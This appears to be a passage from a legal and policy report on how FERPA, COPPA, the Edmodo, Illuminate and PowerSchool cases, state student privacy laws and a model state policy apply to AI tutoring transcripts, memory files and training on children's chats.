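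The district should be able to order deletion, because it must have direct control over how the vendor maintains education records. But the four conditions don't include a deadline for returning or deleting data when a contract ends, so the contract has to set one. The Federation of American Scientists recommends requiring certified deletion, a way for the district to take its data elsewhere, and a full list of subcontractors. These terms are most useful before a company gets into trouble, because a cloud provider generally takes instructions from its customer. If the tutoring company opened the account, the district may need help from the company or from whoever controls it in bankruptcy. A district can avoid this problem by keeping the logs in its own cloud account or exporting them regularly.

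Suppose the fractions tutor's company closed while the girl's father was waiting to see her transcript. If the transcript was an education record, the district would still have to meet the 45-day deadline, even if the company had the only copy. It would have to try to recover the transcript from the company or its cloud provider. If the district failed, the father could complain to the Department, but the Department couldn't restore a transcript that no longer existed.

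FERPA offers little remedy against a vendor, which usually has no federal education funding to lose. The law's five-year ban on access to education records could ruin a tutoring company, but it would hardly matter to AllHere, which had stopped operating. In November 2024, two months after AllHere filed for bankruptcy, Miami-Dade's school district moved to bar the company for three years because it had abandoned a contract there.

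Districts, like families, can't sue a vendor under FERPA. They can sue for breach of contract, but if the vendor is bankrupt, they will probably have to compete with other creditors for whatever money is left. AllHere's largest creditor was Kerr, who claimed a disputed $630,000 commission. Los Angeles has said it suffered no financial harm because it received the services it paid for.

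## The Edmodo order and the US children's online privacy rule

FERPA's duties fall on schools, so a vendor that misuses students' chats faces little direct risk under it. COPPA, the children's online privacy law, applies to the vendor. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces COPPA, and a court can fine a company that breaks it. The law covers what a child under 13 types to a commercial AI tutor whether or not the chat is an education record, so its protection doesn't depend on the meaning of "maintained" in FERPA. In 2023 the Commission used COPPA against Edmodo, a classroom platform that had left schools to handle parental consent. The settlement required Edmodo to delete any models it had built on data it had no right to collect.

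### Whom COPPA covers and what it counts as personal information

Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the Commission's regulation under it, the COPPA Rule, took effect in 2000. The rule binds "operators", meaning people or companies that run a commercial website or online service and collect personal information from its users. It applies if the service is directed to children under 13 or the operator actually knows it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

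The fractions tutor could meet either test. Even if a court thought that a tutor for grades 6 to 12 was aimed mainly at teenagers, the company would know from the class roster that it had sixth graders. The government argued that Edmodo knew it had users under 13 partly because teachers entered each class's grade level. The rule applies to commercial services, so it may not cover a tutor run by a nonprofit such as Khan Academy.

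The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), which contains the Edmodo settlement, lists names, email addresses, recordings of a child's voice, and persistent identifiers that can be used to recognize a user over time and across different sites as personal information. The list also covers any other information about a child or her parents that the operator collects online from the child and links to an identifier on the list.

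That last item describes a tutoring chat well. When the girl types that 1/2 plus 1/3 is 2/5 and the software saves her answer under her name, the company has collected information about her, and it collects information about her parents when she mentions the divorce. This is true whether or not the chat is classwork and whether or not an official put it in a designated place.

However, COPPA covers only what the company collects from the child. It doesn't cover the roster the district uploads, what a teacher types about the girl into the teacher's own chatbot account, or the tutor's replies to her. The memory file is harder to classify. A note that her parents are divorcing repeats what she typed, but the company could argue that its software inferred "anxious about math" and didn't collect it from her.

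Whether telemetry counts as personal information depends on the identifier attached to it. A random code that changes every session can't be used to recognize a child over time, so it probably isn't personal information. If the code is persistent, the company can collect it without parental consent only if it collects no other personal information and uses the code solely to run the service. A tutor that saves what students type can't meet the first condition.

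Before collecting personal information from a child, an operator must tell a parent directly what it collects and how it uses and discloses the information. It must then get verifiable parental consent, which means getting permission in a way that makes it reasonably likely that the person agreeing is the parent. Approved methods include a card payment that notifies the account holder, a quiz that a 12-year-old in the household couldn't reasonably pass, and a comparison of the parent's face with a photo ID. In 2025 the Commission rejected a suggestion that one reply to a text message should be enough, because the child might send the reply.

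Parents can also review the information an operator has collected from their child, have it deleted and stop further collection. The girl's father might be able to ask the tutoring company for what she typed even in Nevada, where her transcript probably isn't an education record. He would get at most her side of the conversation, because the rule doesn't cover the tutor's replies, which would show him how the software responded to the news about the divorce.

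### How Edmodo left consent to schools

The Commission voted 3–0 to refer the case to the Justice Department, which filed it in federal court in California on May 22, 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) describes a platform where teachers ran virtual classrooms with discussions, quizzes, gradebooks and private messages. Any teacher could register for the free version without asking the school. Students signed up with their names and email addresses, and Edmodo also collected data about their devices and rough locations. From at least 2018 until September 2022, it used identifiers from students' devices to show them ads. Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 US students under 13 used the platform in 2020.

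Edmodo's terms of service said that schools and teachers were "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA. Teachers were required to get written consent from every parent, keep the forms and give them to Edmodo if it asked. This clause was near the bottom of the second page of a document that teachers didn't have to open. It mentioned links to a sample permission slip and to more information about the law, but neither link existed. Schools that paid for a subscription signed a contract that mentioned consent only briefly, in an exhibit.

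The government considered two ways a school can help a company get parental consent. The school can agree on the parents' behalf, as their agent, or it can pass the company's notice to parents and collect their answers. According to the complaint, Edmodo set up neither method properly. It never gave schools the direct notice they needed before they could agree for parents, and schools had no authority to agree to advertising anyway. It also didn't tell teachers clearly that it expected them to contact parents, or check whether they had. Some schools wrongly told parents that Edmodo had no ads.

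In the complaint, the government also alleged that pushing this work onto schools without giving them adequate information was an unfair business practice. The Federal Trade Commission said it had never brought such a claim before. The government reasoned that a school can't be solely responsible for complying with a law that also governs the company's data security and retention.

Edmodo's terms also required teachers to guarantee that their school had authorized them, much as OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Teachers do now. The comparison is limited because OpenAI's product is for staff. But a tutoring company that let sixth graders sign up based on a teacher's guarantee would be in much the same position as Edmodo.

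The government alleged that until March 2020, Edmodo had no policy for deleting data and kept everything indefinitely. It had accumulated about 36 million student accounts, only one million of them active. Edmodo then began deleting accounts after two years of inactivity, but the government said it hadn't shown why it needed to keep them even that long.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. Edmodo settled without admitting or denying them, and the court entered the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The order imposed a $6 million penalty but suspended it because Edmodo couldn't pay. The company would owe the full amount if it was found to have misstated its finances. In theory the penalty could have been far larger, since the law then allowed up to $50,120 per violation and each unlawful collection counted separately. Edmodo had stopped offering the platform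 in the United States before the settlement.

### Deleting a model trained on children's chats

The order gave Edmodo 60 days to destroy personal information from accounts that lacked valid consent. It also gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using children's information collected without consent from a parent or school. Edmodo had to confirm both in sworn statements.

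The complaint doesn't describe any model that Edmodo had built, so the second requirement may have had no practical effect on the company, but a tutoring company under the same order could lose its product.

Suppose a company fine-tunes its tutor on 50,000 chats, 2,000 of them from children under 13 whose information it had no valid consent to collect. During fine-tuning, the software adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch of chats, and each adjustment starts from the result of the one before, so one child's chat has no separate place in the finished model. The company can delete the transcript in seconds, but it can't remove the chat's effect on the weights the same way. The order's wording doesn't require it to do so. Instead, the company would have to delete the whole fine-tuned model because it built the model partly on unlawfully collected data.

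The company could keep the original model from before the fine-tuning, as long as nobody had used the children's chats to build it. It could then fine-tune a fresh copy on the other 48,000 chats, but only if it still had them and knew which ones they were. A company that had mixed all its chats together without recording ages or consent might have to discard them all. If the company had fine-tuned the model through another provider's service, it might also have to arrange for the weights to be deleted from that provider's servers.

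The wording is harder to apply to a second generation of models. A company might use its fine-tuned tutor to write thousands of practice dialogues and train a newer model on them. The newer model never processed a child's chat, but children's chats indirectly shaped it, so "in part" could cover it. The company would reply that the dialogues contained no child's personal information. It could make the same argument about chats if it removed names and other identifying details before training. The order doesn't settle either question. Because Edmodo agreed to the order, the case also doesn't establish that the Commission could force an unwilling company to delete a model.

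Still, this remedy can apply to a fine-tuned model even though its weights are probably not an education record under FERPA, because an order like Edmodo's depends only on how the company got its training data.

### What the amended rule changed

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the US children's online privacy rule on April 22, 2025. Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes, so the amended rule now applies to tutoring sessions.

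The rule now expressly forbids companies to keep children's information indefinitely. Each company must post online a written retention policy that states why it collects the information, what business need it has to keep it and when it will delete it. The Commission says this will let parents judge the policy before they consent. The rule sets no maximum retention period, as K-12 Dive noted. The Edmodo order was stricter, requiring the company to delete students' information within a year after its agreement with a school ended, unless the school asked for a different period.

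A tutoring company may keep information only as long as necessary for the purposes for which it was collected. It could probably justify keeping transcripts until the end of the school year so that teachers could follow each student's progress. It would be harder to justify keeping a summary with no expiry date, or keeping old chats in case they turned out to be useful for training.

If a company deletes chats promptly to comply with COPPA, parents have less to inspect under FERPA, and a court is less likely to find that the school "maintained" the chats.

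The amended rule requires separate parental consent before an operator discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) quotes the Commission's commentary that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. In *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025), the law firm Akin reads this as requiring separate, verifiable parental consent. A court might give the commentary less weight than the rule's text, but companies now know how the Commission interprets the rule.

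When the fractions tutor sends the girl's question to a model provider to get a reply, the disclosure is integral because the tutor can't answer without it. If the provider also keeps her question to train its next model, that use isn't integral, so the tutoring company would need either a parent's separate consent or a contract that forbids the provider from training on it.

The Commission's statement doesn't directly cover a company that trains its own model on its users' chats, because the company discloses nothing to a third party. The company still needs consent to use the children's information that way. If a school gave that consent, its validity depends on whether the school had authority to agree to training.

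The amendments also added voiceprints and other biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information. That could matter for a tutor that recognizes students by their voices.

### Why schools still rely on guidance

The Commission's January 2024 proposal would have written a school authorization exception into the rule. The Commission left it out of the final version to avoid a conflict with the Education Department's planned FERPA rule. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) lists the exception among the provisions missing from the amended rule.

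Schools can still consent for parents, because the Commission said it would keep enforcing COPPA in education according to its existing guidance. That guidance goes back to the commentary the Commission published with the original rule in 1999. It lets a school act as the parents' agent if the company first gives the school notice of its practices, and it limits the school's authority to the educational context. This is a thin legal basis for school consent, which many classrooms depend on. A company that follows the guidance has little reason to expect the Commission to act against it, but a court wouldn't necessarily be bound by the guidance.

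### What the district may agree to for a 12-year-old

Under the guidance, the district may consent to the girl's use of the tutor without the company having to contact her parents. The Edmodo order sets out what a proper agreement would contain. The order binds only Edmodo, but other companies could reasonably copy its terms. The agreement must limit the company to educational purposes and describe all the information the company collects and how it will use and disclose that information. A named school employee must confirm that they have authority to agree. The school must be able to review a child's information, stop further collection and order deletion. The company must also give the school a link to its privacy notice and recommend posting it on the school's website. The order doesn't require the school to post the link, so the girl's parents might never learn what the district agreed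 to.

The order defines an educational purpose as any use related to a child's education. The definition excludes commercial purposes unrelated to the service the school requested, such as advertising or building user profiles. The table applies this definition and the Commission's statement on AI training to the girl's session.

| Use of what the girl types | Is the district's consent enough? |
|---|---|
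| Tutoring her and saving the transcript for her teacher | Yes |
| Writing the dashboard summary and sending safety alerts | Yes |
| Keeping a memory file to tutor her later | Probably |
| Sending her questions to a model provider that only writes the replies | Probably |
| Fine-tuning the company's own tutor | Unclear |
| Letting another company train its AI on her chats | Probably not; a parent would have to agree separately |
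| Showing her ads | No |

The memory file is a profile of the girl, but the company builds it to provide the tutoring the school asked for. A note that she has trouble with common denominators fits that purpose. The note about the divorce fits less well and would be hard to defend if the company used it for anything except teaching her.

Fine-tuning is the hardest use to classify. The company would say that training makes the tutor better at explaining fractions, which helps the girl and her classmates. That argument is reasonable if the company uses the chats only to improve the tutor the district pays for. It is much weaker if the company puts the improved model into a product it sells to other customers, because the district didn't ask for that. A company that misclassifies this use could lose the model, so the cautious choice is to get parents' consent or leave out chats from children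 under 13.

It is also unclear whether a parent can go straight to the company when the district has consented on the parent's behalf. The Edmodo order defines direct control as the school's power to review and delete a child's information. A tutoring company might therefore refer the girl's father to the district, as OpenAI does with parents who contact it. The district could retrieve what she typed. But if it argued that the transcript wasn't an education record, the father would have to rely on COPPA, which puts its duties on the company.

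### What changes on her 13th birthday

COPPA defines a child as someone under 13. If the tutor is a general service that falls under the rule only because the company knows some of its users are under 13, then once a student turns 13, the company can collect what they type without consent from their parents or the district. In a seventh-grade class, the rule might cover some students but not others.

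Turning 13 may make no practical difference if the tutor is aimed mainly at younger children, because the company that runs it generally has to treat every user as a child. A service that is directed to children but doesn't target them as its main audience can ask for users' ages and apply the rule only to those under 13.

When a student turns 13, her earlier chats probably stay under the children's online privacy rule. The rule's retention limits apply to information that a company collected from a child, and she was a child when she typed those chats. A company that wants to train only on teenagers' chats therefore has to check how old each student was on the day of the chat. If it relied on students' current ages, it would include chats from when she was 12 as soon as she turned 13.

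A student's 13th birthday doesn't affect her parents' rights under FERPA, so for several years afterward they may be able to see her records but have no COPPA right to make a company delete her new chats.

### The request for a federal investigation of Google

Members of Congress have asked the Commission to examine Google, a much larger company than Edmodo. In November 2026, Google announced that students would lose access to its search engine in school accounts unless their schools also allowed AI features. On December 1, Representatives Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal led nearly 40 members in a letter to the Justice Department and the Commission. They asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Google is using a search monopoly to protect its AI products, and the Commission to investigate technology companies' effects on students, including whether the companies "violate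 data privacy protections" (letter quoted in Charles, 2026, *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*). The three representatives also asked Google what data its education tools collect.

Neither agency appears to have responded publicly by early December. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Google to explain its research on AI in schools (Keith, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*, 2026). In November, Senator Ed Markey said the search policy put schools in an "impossible position" (CBS News, *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*, 2026).

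On the day of the letter, parents from eight states filed a class action in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want an order removing Gemini from Google's education products and are not asking for damages, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Google said it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and would review the claims.

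COPPA may not fit the complaint about search well. The rule forbids an operator from requiring a child to give more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. Google's condition concerns a setting that the school's administrator controls, so the Commission would have to show that turning on the AI features makes children give Google more information than a search requires.

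The unfairness claim against Edmodo is a closer precedent, but Edmodo gave schools too little information to consent properly. Google's services stay off in K–12 accounts until an administrator turns them on, and the lawmakers object that schools have too little choice. The Commission would have to argue that a school can't validly consent for parents when refusing means losing a search engine its students rely on, a question the Edmodo case didn't raise. The Commission has since acted against another school technology company, Illuminate, but over a data breach.

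## The Illuminate and PowerSchool breaches and state student privacy laws

COPPA covers little of what a student types after she turns 13, and FERPA may not cover a chat that her school never "maintained". Many state student privacy laws have neither limit. California, Illinois and Connecticut define protected data broadly enough to include a tutoring transcript, regardless of who stored it or why. New York ties its law more closely to FERPA, so it is less clear whether that law covers a transcript.

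In November 2025, attorneys general in California, Connecticut and New York used state student privacy laws against Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a data breach. A larger breach at PowerSchool has since led to lawsuits and official investigations in the United States and Canada. The official lists of stolen data include some very old records and very personal notes, but no chats with an AI tutor.

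### How hackers got into Illuminate

Schools use Illuminate's software to track attendance, grades, behavior and mental health. Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways From California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement* (2025) dates the intrusion from December 28, 2021, to January 8, 2022. The hackers logged in with the credentials of an employee who had left years earlier and downloaded unencrypted database files. Connecticut investigators also found that Illuminate had failed to monitor its platforms for suspicious activity, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025).

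The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that the hackers accessed the data of 10.1 million students. About 4.7 million of them were in the three states that settled with the company: 3 million in California, 1.7 million in New York and 28,610 in Connecticut. Connecticut's announcement also quotes California's attorney general as saying that the breach affected more than 434,000 California students, without explaining why this differs from the 3 million figure.

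Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in California, the Illuminate breach affected 49 school districts and the stolen data included students' race, special education status and coded medical information. The FTC alleged that an outside vendor had warned Illuminate about security weaknesses almost two years before the breach, and that the company told schools about the breach later than it had promised. Some districts waited nearly two years to be notified, according to Government Technology's *FTC Mandates Security Overhaul for Ed-Tech Company After Breaches*.

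Illuminate agreed on November 6, 2025, to pay $3.25 million to California, $1.7 million to New York and $150,000 to Connecticut, a total of $5.1 million. That is about a dollar per affected student in California and New York and five dollars in Connecticut. Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025) describes the case as the first enforcement action under California's and Connecticut's student privacy laws and the second major one under New York's Education Law 2-d. Illuminate must also inventory its data, limit how long it retains data, establish a right to delete it, and bring its contracts with Connecticut districts into line with that state's law.

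### What the federal order lets Illuminate keep

The FTC brought its case under its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, not under COPPA. Illuminate settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final on June 5, 2026. The order includes no fine because, as the FTC told commenters, it can't seek civil penalties for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Each violation of the order could cost Illuminate more than $50,000.

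The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave Illuminate 90 days to delete student information that it didn't reasonably need for its contracted services and that its customers hadn't asked it to keep. Illuminate must not collect more information than those services require. It must also publish a schedule that gives, for each kind of information, the purpose for keeping it, the business need and a time limit for deleting it.

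The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, influenced this part of the order. EPIC had objected that the proposed version would let Illuminate keep anything it held "in connection with" a product, a phrase that could cover almost any use. The FTC replaced the phrase with a test of reasonable necessity, which EPIC welcomed in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026). EPIC also wanted the company to delete data regardless of its contracts, but the FTC refused, citing schools' day-to-day needs.

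The order binds only Illuminate, but the FTC could seek similar terms from a tutoring company. The order covers information "from or about an individual consumer", which would include everything the girl typed about fractions and about her parents. Under such terms, the company could keep her transcript if the district had asked it to, but not just because nobody had set a deletion date. Unlike the Edmodo order, the Illuminate order's deletion provision doesn't mention models trained on student data.

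### The PowerSchool intrusion

PowerSchool's student information system holds enrollment, attendance, medical and academic records. On December 19, 2024, a hacker used a subcontractor's stolen password to enter PowerSource, the company's customer support portal. The company's own users could log in to PowerSource without a second proof of identity. Support staff could use the portal to enter individual schools' systems, and many schools had left that connection permanently on. The hacker ran a script that copied one table of students and one of educators. PowerSchool discovered the theft on December 28, when it received a ransom demand, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025).

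The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* puts the total affected at 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers. PowerSchool says 18,000 districts or schools use its products, and the breach affected about 6,500 of them.

PowerSchool paid a ransom, and the hackers showed it a video of the data being deleted. In May 2025, someone used the same data to demand money from school boards, including those in Toronto and neighboring Peel. PowerSchool attributed the second demand to a rogue member of the group. A 19-year-old student pleaded guilty in Massachusetts to hacking and extortion charges, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that October.

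The intrusion may have begun earlier. Someone used the same password to enter PowerSource in August and September 2024, but the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025) notes that the system's access logs didn't go back far enough to show whether anyone had then opened the student records, which schools had kept for decades.

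### Sixty years of student records

Ontario's commissioner asked 20 school boards and the provincial education ministry how old their stolen data was. Peel's student records went back to 1965, and Toronto's to 1985. One small board, Northeastern Catholic, lost nothing from before 2020. Many of the institutions acknowledged that some of the data had no use once a student had left. The commissioner concluded that the hacker could not have taken those records if the boards had destroyed them on a reasonable schedule. Few of the boards' contracts with PowerSchool included a schedule for destroying records.

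Newfoundland and Labrador had a similar problem. Anyone who attended school there from 1995 onward, or had a child in school, probably lost data, according to the provincial commissioner's report as quoted by CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station. The commissioner's office also found, in *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*, that the education department had no authority to collect the health-care numbers of 244,917 current and former students. A retention schedule wouldn't have fixed that, because the department should never have had the numbers.

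Some of the stolen data was more personal than grades. Ontario's list includes medical conditions, the names of people allowed to pick up a child, locker combinations, and principals' disciplinary notes. School authorities in Alberta reported losing details of custody arrangements. PowerSchool disputed part of the Alberta account, saying the medical data consisted of limited alert notes and the hacker took no separate tables about parents.

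### Lawsuits and investigations since the breach

Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* alleges that the company advertised strong security but stored sensitive data unencrypted, gave contractors too much access and kept information it didn't need. PowerSchool had reported 881,249 victims in the state. Texas is suing under its consumer protection and identity theft statutes, not a student privacy law. It is asking for up to $10,000 for each violation of the consumer protection statute and $2,000 to $50,000 for each violation of the identity theft statute. North Carolina's attorney general also opened an investigation, and the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Is Investigating PowerSchool Over Data Breach* put the number affected there at nearly 4 million.

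Families and teachers filed more than fifty class actions, which a judicial panel consolidated in a federal court in San Diego. On March 18, 2026, the judge allowed many of the claims to go ahead, including negligence, breach of fiduciary duty and violations of California's medical and consumer privacy laws. He also let some claims proceed against Bain Capital, PowerSchool's majority owner. This account comes from *In re PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. and PowerSchool Group, LLC*, by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms leading the plaintiffs' case. The ruling doesn't establish that the companies did anything wrong, but it means that families who can't sue under FERPA may still be able to sue a vendor that loses their children's records. None of the claims on the firm's list requires them to prove that a school "maintained" those records.

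The Canadian commissioners concentrated on the schools. In Ontario and Alberta, they found that school authorities had failed to protect students' data, partly because they hadn't supervised PowerSchool. Ontario's boards couldn't get the company's latest security audits until the commissioner intervened, even though many of their contracts entitled them to those audits.

### What a stolen transcript would reveal

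A tutoring company that kept every transcript could build an archive like Peel's fairly quickly. If a student had three sessions a week and the company deleted each transcript after a year, a hacker would find about 110 of hers. If the company kept them from sixth grade until she graduated from high school, the hacker would find more than 750, including some from when she was 12.

Each transcript can also hold more information than a row in a gradebook. The gradebook would show that the girl did badly on fractions, while the transcript would also show that her parents were divorcing and that she had stayed at her father's the night before. PowerSchool's customers had fields for custody arrangements because staff needed to know who could collect a child, whereas the tutor has similar information because a child happened to mention it.

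Districts would also find it harder to tell families what was stolen if a hacker took tutoring transcripts. When a hacker steals from a database with labeled fields, the district can say which fields were taken. With transcripts, the district would not know which students had written about divorce, illness or abuse until someone searched the text, and the search would expose those remarks to more people.

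Deleting transcripts protects students less if the company keeps its memory files, where a thief could find sensitive details, such as a note about a divorce, without reading a whole tutoring session. Any schedule for deleting transcripts should therefore also cover the summaries and memory notes that the software makes from them.

### Four state laws compared

Unlike FERPA, the student privacy laws of California, Illinois, Connecticut and New York put duties directly on vendors. California passed its Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), now called KOPIPA, in 2014. New York added section 2-d to its Education Law the same year, and Connecticut enacted its Student Data Privacy Law in 2016. Illinois strengthened its Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) with amendments that took effect in 2021.

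| | Protected data | Improving products | Deletion | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Identifiable material that a student, parent or school gives the vendor, or that the vendor gathers about a student | Vendor may improve its own service; it may use de-identified data for its other educational products | When the school asks | Attorney general, through the state's unfair competition law |
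| Illinois | Much the same, plus information linked to identifiable material | Allowed with data not associated with an identified student | When the school asks, and once the vendor no longer needs the data under its agreement | Attorney general, through the consumer fraud law |
| Connecticut | Student information, student records and content that students create | Allowed with de-identified data | When the school board or a parent asks, and at the end of the contract | Attorney general brought the Illuminate case |
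| New York | Identifiable information from a school's student records | State regulations treat use of identifiable data to develop or improve products as a banned commercial purpose | Contract must state what happens to the data when it expires | State Education Department and attorney general |

California's definition covers the girl's transcript in two ways. She created her messages while using a school service, and the company gathered the whole exchange through that service. The statute's examples of protected data include text messages, documents, search activity and evaluations. The definition applies even if no one at the school filed the transcript or knew that it existed.

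The teacher's summary and the safety alert also qualify because both describe an identified student, and the memory file should qualify for the same reason. The objection that a note such as "anxious about math" is only a software inference is weaker here than under COPPA, because California's list of examples includes evaluations, which are also conclusions about a student. As under FERPA, telemetry probably counts only if someone can trace it to the student. The fine-tuned model is the one item that probably falls outside the definition, unless someone could get it to reproduce what she wrote.

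Illinois gives the same results for all six items, but since 2021 it has also let parents of public school students inspect their child's covered information, whether the school or the vendor maintains it. Parents can also ask for a copy and for corrections of factual errors. If an Illinois court adopted Nevada's narrow reading of "maintained", the girl's parents could lose their FERPA right to the transcript but still read it under state law.

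Connecticut's statute fits an AI tutor even more directly. Its own definition of a student record includes information acquired from a student through educational software that a teacher or other school employee assigned to her. The transcript meets that definition as soon as the company saves it. The summary and memory file are less clearly student records because the software wrote them, but they should still count as student information. Contracts must also include a way for parents to review and correct identifying information.

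New York's Education Law 2-d offers the least protection beyond FERPA. It covers identifiable information from a school's student records that the vendor received from the school under a written agreement. The class roster plainly qualifies. The girl's messages are in doubt, as they are under FERPA, because they went straight to the company. If a court didn't accept under FERPA that the company was holding them for the school, it might not accept it under Education Law 2-d either. The Illuminate case doesn't resolve this question, because Illuminate's software held attendance, grades and similar records that schools themselves keep.

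But New York is stricter than California about training. If the girl's transcript is protected in New York, the company can't fine-tune its tutor on an identifiable copy, because the state's regulations treat improving a product as a commercial purpose. California's law lets a company use student information to develop and improve its own service, which could include fine-tuning the tutor the district already uses. A company with customers in both states would need to separate the two states' chats or follow New York's rule for everyone.

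The California, Illinois and Connecticut laws can also apply when a teacher tells students to sign up for an AI tutor without the district's approval, where FERPA's protection is doubtful. They cover services that operators designed and marketed for school use, and their basic duties apply even without a signed contract. They usually wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that students use for homework.

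As with FERPA, a practical weakness of these laws is that families depend largely on officials to enforce them. The Illuminate settlement came nearly four years after the breach. A state attorney general is also more likely to pursue a company that has lost millions of records than one that refuses to show one parent a transcript.

### A model law that would require chat logs

State lawmakers have begun to regulate AI in schools more directly. Ohio's 2025 budget law, for instance, required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026 but left much of the content to the districts. *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools*, a model state policy published in February 2026, covers chat records themselves. It comes from ExcelinEd, an education group founded by former Florida governor Jeb Bush, and has no legal force unless a state enacts it.

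Under the model, a company whose teaching tool includes a chatbot would have to keep "transparent and auditable records" of all the chatbot's conversations with students under 18. Authorized school staff could read them, and so could parents who asked. The transcript of the fractions session would clearly be covered, so the girl's parents wouldn't have to argue over whether it was "maintained". It is less clear that they could see the memory file, which contains the software's notes about conversations rather than the conversations themselves.

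The model would ban companies from using identifiable student information to train or improve AI models, but they could use de-identified data if the district approved and other privacy laws allowed it. This is stricter than California's law, which lets a company improve its own service without asking the district. The model would also require districts to tell families in plain language when they use AI tools for teaching, so parents would at least know there might be a transcript to ask for.

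The model excludes tools that only teachers use, such as Claude for Teachers, even if a teacher has typed in details about a student. It also excludes software that isn't designed for instruction, tutoring or feedback, so the maker of a general chatbot could argue that the law doesn't apply to its product. The model contains no penalties and no right for parents to sue, so a state would have to add a means of enforcement or rely on its existing consumer protection laws.

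### Keeping logs and deleting them

ExcelinEd's model also requires a tool to collect and store only the minimum data it needs for its "intended instructional function". An AI tutor doesn't need a year-old transcript to teach fractions, and may not need last week's. Read strictly, this clause would forbid keeping the chat records that the model's next section requires. A court would probably let the specific duty to keep those records override the general duty to minimize data, but it would be better for a state to put that in the law.

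Companies have good reasons to keep transcripts for a while. Transcripts are evidence of an AI tutor's mistakes, and the model would require companies to monitor their tools for errors and bias, which they can't do well without examples. However, the Illuminate and PowerSchool breaches show the danger of keeping student data without a clear limit, and transcripts would be among the more revealing data a school vendor could lose.

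The federal order against Illuminate suggests how the two aims could fit together. The order lets the company keep data that a school has requested or that a law requires, so a company under similar terms could obey a state law on chat records. But that company would still need a published reason for holding the data and a date for deleting it.

The most important detail in ExcelinEd's model is therefore how long companies may keep chat records, which the model leaves blank. The text reads "[X amount of time] or at the end of a contract or service", and each state would choose the limit. Contracts can run for many years, so a state that chose the end of the contract could let a company keep a child's conversations from sixth grade until she graduated. A better limit would be a few weeks after the school year ends, with notice to parents before deletion so they could ask for copies. The company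 would have to pause deletion for any family whose request was still open.

Checking for errors and bias doesn't require the same records. Reviewers measuring how often the tutor explains common denominators badly don't need to know which child asked, so they could use a sample with identifying details removed. Those details are difficult to remove from free text, and a sample containing a missed name would still be a risk, though a much smaller one than a complete archive.

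The company should keep its access log, which records who opened each student's chats, longer than its other records. If a hacker used a stolen password to get into the tutor in August and the company noticed only in December, the log would show whether anyone had read the girl's transcript. It would need to record her account number and the time, but not what she wrote.

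## Training on tutoring transcripts, and a public dataset of them

A company that removes all identifying information from students' chats can generally publish them, or train a model on them, without asking parents, because FERPA requires consent only for identifiable information. How well this protects students depends on how thorough the removal is. A public dataset of tutoring sessions released in 2026 shows how researchers remove this information and what they can miss. A company that trains on chats that still identify students needs some other permission under FERPA, which a tutoring contract may not provide.

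### 4,654 math sessions from UPchieve

The dataset comes from the National Tutoring Observatory, a research project with members at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which contains 4,654 math sessions from UPchieve, a US nonprofit. UPchieve gives low-income middle and high school students free online tutoring at any hour, often within ten minutes of a request. The sessions range from sixth-grade math to calculus and average 59 messages, 25 of them from the student.

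UPchieve's tutors are people, whom it calls academic coaches. But the students' messages are much like what the 12-year-old typed about fractions, so they are about as hard to de-identify. With an AI tutor, a personal fact saved in its memory file can also reappear in the logs of later sessions. It is not known whether students confide more in software than in a stranger online.

Kizilcec and colleagues don't report what students or parents agreed to, and they don't give a license for the data. They describe the dataset as open to researchers, educators and developers, subject to "appropriate governance and access controls", and mention training large language models as one use. Other datasets have clearer terms. For *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022), a set of elementary math lessons, parents and teachers consented to future research on the de-identified data, and users had to promise not to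 use it to surveil or punish teachers. People who want *MathMentorDB* must agree to use it only for noncommercial research and not to identify anyone or share the raw data.

FERPA may cover only some of UPchieve's sessions. According to Results for America, some students join on their own, while others attend partner schools where teachers can assign the tutoring. A partner school could argue that UPchieve keeps the logs of its students' sessions on the school's behalf. UPchieve isn't acting for any school when a student signs up alone. Kizilcec and colleagues don't separate the two groups.

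### How well software removes names

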